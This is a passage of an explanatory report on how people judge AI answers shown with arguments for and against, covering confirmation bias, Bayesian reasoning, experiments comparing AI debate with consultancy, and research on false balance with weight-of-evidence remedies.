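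Guess and Coppock estimate that reading two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief that the death penalty deters crime by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty itself rose by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to the slightly corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

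The most direct test of polarisation compares people who read the mixed pair of reports with people who read two inconclusive ones. Opponents who read the mixed pair were 0.06 points less opposed than those who read the inconclusive reports, a difference well within chance, and they believed slightly more in deterrence. If mixed evidence polarised people, they would have been more opposed.

Guess and Coppock also ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three topics, 23 of 24 estimates showed people moving in the direction of the evidence. These are averages, so a few people may have moved the other way. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarisation happens after mixed evidence but is infrequent. They distinguish it from a shift from a neutral view to a moderate one, where someone is only forming an opinion.

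The reports in these experiments were also calm summaries of research. Guess and Coppock suspect people may react differently when opposing sides insult each other. This is another reason to keep AI-written arguments impersonal.

### When a prior belief is a reasonable guide

Rating a study more highly when it agrees with one's beliefs isn't necessarily a bias. If a study contradicts something a person has good reason to believe, they should suspect an error in the study. Bayes' rule shows how strong that suspicion should be.

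Suppose a study has a 50% chance of being sound. Sound studies reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time, so a study of unknown quality is right 70% of the time. A reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, then sees one study that supports it and one that contradicts it.

Judging each study separately, the reader should give the supporting study a 60% chance of being sound and the contradicting one a 34% chance. But both studies together should leave the reader's odds on the claim at 4 to 1, because the supporting study multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.3 and the contradicting one by 0.3 / 0.7. An unbiased reader can therefore show biased assimilation in their ratings without polarising.

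The mistake is using the prior belief twice. If the reader treats 60% and 34% as the quality of the two studies and weighs the results accordingly, the odds rise to 6.4 to 1 and the reader's belief rises from 80% to 87%. Someone who started at 20% and made the same mistake would fall to 13%. The two readers would have polarised after reading evidence that should not have changed either one's belief.

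Polarisation doesn't prove that someone reasoned badly. Guess and Coppock point out that Bayesian readers can move further apart after seeing the same evidence if they disagree about what each result would mean. For example, one reader may take high murder rates in states with the death penalty as a sign that it fails to deter murder, while another thinks that violent states are more likely to adopt it.

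Checking unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones is easier to recognise as a bias. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Suppose the arguments for and against an AI answer contain four flaws each, and a reader finds half the flaws when reading critically but a quarter when skimming. The reader will find two flaws in the unwelcome case and one in the welcome case, although both are equally flawed. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a remedy aimed at this habit, which is to consider the opposite.

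### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether AI debate helps people who already hold strong views. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones, for example that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. One claim they assessed was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

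Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and answered again. Judges could question the AI systems but could not see the sources. In consultancy, the single AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes it a weak baseline. Each protocol had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
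|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Brier score, all (lower is better) | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |

Final accuracy was significantly higher with debate than with consultancy, by 10 percentage points overall and by 15.2 points among mainstream judges. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Accuracy rose by about 7 points with debate in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most. The advantage over consultancy differed because consultancy lowered accuracy among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptics. That contrast between the groups is also uncertain (p = 0.13).

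Debate also led to better Brier scores than consultancy. Judges' stated probabilities scored worse than a constant answer of 50% before a debate and slightly better than it afterwards, whereas consultancy made their scores much worse. Judges remained overconfident under both protocols, especially when they were more than 80% confident.

When the consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time, so stubbornness was not the main problem in consultancy. Debate mostly protected judges from this kind of persuasion. Among judges who began with more than about 70% confidence in a correct answer, 13.1% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Among those who were equally confident but wrong, 33.3% corrected their answer after a debate and 41.9% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

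Part of debate's advantage may come from the order of the sessions and the choice of judges. The researchers ran all the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were only about 2 points more accurate, but careful people may also learn more from arguments.

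The experiment is also a mild test of confirmation bias, because judges' general views had little bearing on the specific claims. Mainstream judges' first answers were only 2 to 4 points more accurate than those of sceptics.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose questions where people's general beliefs mattered more. Their five experiments with 507 people covered ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Participants first said whether they thought the technology existed, then judged a more specific pair of statements about it. They judged the statements again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning one copy as a consultant.

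| What people did | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it in a group | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is the only significant change (p = 0.028). In that experiment, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. People who began with the false general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, and those who began with the true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Both groups moved towards the truth instead of polarising, though neither group's gain is significant on its own.

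A significant gain in one group and none in another doesn't mean the two gains differ significantly. Carro and colleagues report no direct test between debate and consultancy for people, but their figures allow a rough one. The gains differ by 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 36. However, the debate group started well below chance, so random guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Final accuracy is a safer comparison, and it differs by 9 points, with an interval of about −6 to 24.

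A larger sample mostly solves the problem of the low start. The people in the two discussion experiments read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it. Adding them gives 324 readers, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That is clearly better than chance, so the debates probably helped. But this 10-point gain is not significantly larger than the change in the consultancy group, which had only 80 people.

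Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57% to 73% but did not make them more accurate. Debate readers' confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

### Model judges

Debate helped model judges less reliably. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite significant. The accuracy of three other commercial models did not change significantly. The models could already answer many of the questions, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Small open models did worse, and the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was 67.7% accurate when the case for the true answer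 came first and 27.3% accurate when it came second, so the model was largely responding to the order.

The researchers also used prompts to give the judge models a true or false general belief. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate. With the true belief, it rose from 86.4% to 99.5%. This looks like the polarisation that researchers have struggled to find in people, but GPT-5.2 may have been following instructions, because the prompt told models to answer from the assigned perspective as well as to revise it for strong reasons. Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief.

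Assigned beliefs don't always make model judges less accurate. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and it answered correctly after up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% without a persona. Model judges with personas are therefore a poor guide to how people with the same beliefs would respond.

### How the AI's answer creates a prior

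Readers with no opinion acquire one as soon as they see the AI's answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they can reasonably be 80% confident in its answer, which puts them in the same position as the reader with the two conflicting studies. They may rightly suspect that the case against the AI contains an error. But if they discount that case because it disagrees with the AI, they count the AI's record twice. Two arguments that should cancel out would raise their confidence in the AI's answer from 80% to 87%.

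This could also make readers check the two cases unevenly, as Edwards and Smith found with people's own beliefs. A reader who looks for flaws mainly in the case against the AI's answer will tend to find them there, and will miss flaws in the case for the answer when it is wrong.

### Recording a judgement first

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's gives them an independent view to compare with it. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues can't show whether this reduces bias, because all participants answered first. Choosing first did not reduce overreliance in the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where the AI argued directly against the person's choice. Stating an answer may also make people more reluctant to give it up.

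A recorded answer is still useful as information. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and their errors on true-or-false claims are independent. The AI is then right 86% of the time when they agree and 73% of the time when they disagree. Because 73% is above the break-even points of 60% and 64% from the experiments with two written cases, showing an opposing case after every disagreement would probably lower accuracy slightly.

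### Hiding the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's answer prevents it from creating a prior, but doesn't remove the reader's own beliefs. The earlier experiments suggested that hiding the answer may also lower accuracy when the AI is right. The judges in the COVID-19 and technology debates never saw a separate AI verdict, so those results can't show the effect of hiding one.

A designer could instead show the AI's answer after both cases, as suggested earlier, and have a computer combine it with a probability that the reader has already recorded. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the reader is 60% sure that its answer is wrong, the combined odds are 4 × (0.4 / 0.6), which makes the AI's answer 73% likely. The reader would have to be more than 80% sure that the answer is wrong to overrule it.

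This method uses each source of evidence once, but it needs well-calibrated readers whose errors are independent of the AI's. The COVID-19 judges were most overconfident at the confidence levels that would overrule the AI. A designer would therefore have to adjust readers' stated probabilities using their past results.

### Pooling several judges

After collecting participants' answers, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest of any human protocol in the study.

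Most of that gain came from the debates. Individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added about 1 point and weighted voting about 4. Weighted voting gave the correct answer in two more of the 72 groups than simple majority voting did.

The average also combines very different results. The weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time when most of a group began with the true general belief, but only 44.4% of the time when most began with the false one. A majority vote amplifies its members' shared tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right 44% of the time, their majority is right only 41% of the time. A designer who doesn't know which belief is true can therefore do no more than recruit people with varied views.

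Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, but it made people more confident. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Panels of models with assigned beliefs also benefited from variety. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When seven judges drawn from different models held a discussion without having to reach a consensus, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

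## False balance when the evidence is one-sided

False balance means giving two sides equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. A two-sided presentation can have this effect, leading people who have good reason to favour one answer to think the question is open. This is the opposite mistake to confirmation bias, which leads readers to give a prior belief too much weight.

The idea of false balance comes from criticism of the news, especially coverage of climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with its causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural variation could explain all the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff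 and Boykoff consider closest to what scientists thought. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and about 6% emphasised doubts about it.

Coverage of global warming became more balanced as scientists became more certain. In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasised the human contribution. That changed in 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report and a small group of sceptics was becoming prominent. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks", used by reporters who lack the time or expertise to check a claim. A designer who can't check an AI's answers is in much the same position. Balance is also easier to produce with a language model, which can write an opposing paragraph about anything, while a reporter has to find a dissenting expert.

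### Why equal space suggests equal support

Readers who can't assess the evidence may judge how much support each side has by how much space it gets. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested this with the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated article. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that they were less certain because they thought experts were divided.

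*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which the balanced article also made people less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. According to the blog post *Tipping the scales on false balance* (2013), Dixon and Clarke found that a balanced article lowered confidence in vaccine safety more than one presenting only claims of a link. Perhaps readers were more suspicious of the one-sided article.

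These people had only an article to go on, so it was reasonable for them to treat its balance as a clue. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether the effect survives when people know how many experts are on each side. In one experiment, 393 people each saw a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading US economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

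The comments made people perceive less agreement on the two issues where the economists largely agreed, but had little effect on the two where the economists were divided. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the first two issues to guide government policy. The distortion was clearest when Koehler asked for a general impression of agreement, and was not significant when people predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree. Asking readers for a number may therefore reduce the distortion.

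In three other experiments, about 740 people estimated the overall review scores of ten films from counts of positive, mixed and negative reviews. When they also saw excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, they distinguished less sharply between acclaimed films and mediocre ones. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt first. In that experiment, their estimates for the two kinds of film differed by an average of 35.1 points out of 100 without excerpts and 30.5 with them. A display that makes readers study each side's argument closely could therefore increase the distortion.

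Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not fully allow for the fact that someone picked a comment from a small minority. Seeing two positions may pull their estimates towards an even split, and open conflict may make them feel less certain about everything. All of these could apply to an AI display, where the opposing paragraph exists only because the designer asked for it, takes up half the page and contradicts the other half.

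### How far a statement of the evidence repairs the damage

One remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. (The logarithm used in numerical displays has a similar name.) Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, tested such statements in three experiments on climate change. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), participants read claims such as "climate change is not a problem", either alone or paired with the views of climate scientists. The claims lowered perceived expert consensus even when paired, whether or not their source had expertise. Perceived consensus did not drop among people who then read a statement about the broader consensus, and their belief in climate change rose.

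In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) placed the statement before the article instead. They asked 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The statement described studies that put the figure at 97%, and a separate warning explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public.

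| What people read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Falsely balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| Consensus statement, then the article | 86.1% |
| Statement and warning, then the article | 83.9% |

The article lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, a barely significant drop, and did not significantly change people's own acceptance of human-caused warming. The warning brought the estimate back to about where it would have been without the article. The consensus statement raised the estimate much further, but left it 11 points below the true figure.

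Different baselines partly explain why these results look like a complete correction, while Koehler's participants misjudged the consensus even with the exact figures in front of them. Cook and colleagues compared their readers with people who had read nothing, whereas Koehler compared people who saw figures and comments with people who saw only the figures. No group in the climate experiment read the statement without the article, so the article may still have lowered estimates by a few points. Such statements can raise estimates on their own. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, people who read one put scientific agreement at about 90%, compared with 84% in the control group. Weight-of-evidence statements can therefore outweigh the effect of false balance without eliminating it.

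The position of the figures on the page may not matter much. Koehler put them above the comments for some people and below the comments for others, and found no significant difference in perceived agreement.

### What false balance costs in an AI display

Suppose an AI's answer is 95% likely to be right. A reader who doesn't know the subject sees two fluent paragraphs of equal length, one for the answer and one against, but not the AI's verdict. The reader concludes that the answer is 55% likely to be right.

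Someone who knew the AI's record would have started with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the answer. A belief of 55% corresponds to odds of about 1.2 to 1. To justify that drop, the paragraphs would have to be about 15.5 times as likely to appear if the answer were wrong as if it were right. But the model writes an opposing paragraph for every answer, so its existence is no evidence, and only its content could justify a change.

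A reader who leaves at 55% has an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.45² + 0.05 × 0.55² = 0.208, while one who stayed at 95% would score 0.048. Accuracy need not fall, because a reader at 55% still chooses the AI's answer and is right 95% of the time. But readers differ, and when their average belief is close to 50%, some will fall below it and reject the AI's answer. The third row of this table is for a case where 70% of readers leave with a belief of 65% and the rest with 35%, whether or not the AI is right.

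| Belief that the AI's answer is right | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.048 |
| 55% | 95% | 0.208 |
| 65% for most readers, 35% for the rest | 68% | 0.219 |
| 50%, so readers guess | 50% | 0.250 |

The 68% is invented, but it is close to the 72% that Si and colleagues' fact-checking results imply for an AI this accurate. The 72% reflects a drop in readers' accuracy when the AI was right and they were shown both cases. The second row shows harm that an experiment would miss if it recorded only people's verdicts. A reader who is right but barely confident may waste time checking further or fail to act on a sound answer.

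These readers can reasonably conclude that the odds are even if the display doesn't show the AI's track record and the arguments seem equally good. Much of the problem is missing information, which a designer can supply, but Koehler's results suggest that some distortion will remain.

### Comparing the remedies

Stating the balance of evidence has the best experimental support. A display could say, for example, that 95% of the AI's answers to similar questions have been right. The main drawback is that this figure may be wrong. If the AI's answers are right only 80% of the time, a reader who believes the 95% figure has an expected Brier score of 0.183. That is worse than the 0.160 from believing the correct figure, but better than the 0.223 from staying at 55%. If the AI is right less than 75% of the time, believing the 95% figure is worse than staying at 55%. Designers should therefore calculate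 the figure from past results rather than ask the model how sure it is.

The experiments also tested statements about what human experts think, and readers may respond differently to an AI's track record. A number alone may be too dull to influence readers who also see two paragraphs of argument. Koehler cites a study in which a numerical statement did more to protect people's beliefs about vaccines when it came with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. But a more persuasive statement of the AI's record would also make readers more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

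Another remedy is to give the stronger side more space. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who defines balance in science coverage as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". If a 200-word display applied this literally to an answer that is 95% likely to be right, it would have 190 words for the answer and 10 against. Ten words are rarely enough to explain an error, so readers would see almost none of the argument they need when the AI is wrong.

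Readers may also fail to infer the weight of evidence from the number of people on each side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 students a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. The programme had either three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, or five advocates and one opponent. The opponents' arguments made students less willing to be vaccinated, and outnumbering the opponents did not reliably reduce this effect, even when every guest spoke. Inattention probably doesn't explain the result, since about 80% of students in the two larger experiments remembered how many guests were on each side. But Schmid and colleagues kept the number of arguments the same, so adding arguments for vaccination might still work better than adding advocates.

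Warning people about false balance was more successful. In both experiments that included a warning, a short explanation before the programme reduced the harm to students' confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get it, though the effects were small. But a warned reader may also dismiss the opposing case when it is right. The climate and vaccine experiments could not test for this, because the consensus view was always correct.

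A designer could also show the opposing case only when the AI is unsure. This would prevent false balance on most settled questions, but of 1,000 answers that are each 95% likely to be right, about 50 would be wrong and shown without an opposing case.

Finally, the model could always look for an opposing case and report when it finds no good one. Suppose it finds none for 90% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, the model would report no good opposing case for 875 of the 1,000, and 97.7% of those 875 would be right. The other 125 would come with an opposing case, and 24% of them would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Readers would see far fewer opposing cases, and each would be a better reason to recheck the answer.

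However, 20 wrong answers would come with a reassuring report. The report would be useless if the model failed to find a case against right and wrong answers equally often, which could happen if it shares the blind spots of the model that answered. Designers would need to measure how often it fails for each, on questions with known answers, before using the report.

### Facts and values

Equal space is easier to defend when people disagree about values. Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of 367 articles on what to do about global warming balanced calls for urgent, mandatory action against more cautious, voluntary approaches. They count this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, since scientists can estimate what a policy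 would achieve, but whether it is worth doing also depends on people's values.

Many questions mix factual claims with value judgments. One of Koehler's statements was that letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare. Of the economists, 86% agreed and 4% disagreed. In the dissenting comment, an economist granted that this was probably a good policy but objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare and that "some people will lose". That objection is partly about fairness, and labelling the statement "95% likely to be true" would hide that part.

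*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum post, recommends that an AI system separate factual claims from value judgements instead of just presenting "both sides". For example, a display about taxi fares could state how likely higher prices are to bring out more taxis. It could then give the arguments about whether this justifies making some people wait or pay more, without assigning either side a probability. Accuracy and Brier scores can measure how well readers judge the factual question, but not the value question, because it has no agreed right answer.

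AI developers' published guidelines favour objectivity but leave designers to decide how much space a weak case should get. OpenAI's summary of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, describes the aim as "avoiding steering users with an agenda, defaulting to objectivity". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that one section is headed "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI adds that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so this default would not necessarily stop a developer from requesting two equal paragraphs on a settled question. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI cites respect for "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as its reason for having models follow instructions.

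A model may also depart from its guidelines. In *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Designers therefore need to test what the model writes about questions where the evidence is clearly one-sided, and ask readers how likely they think each answer is.
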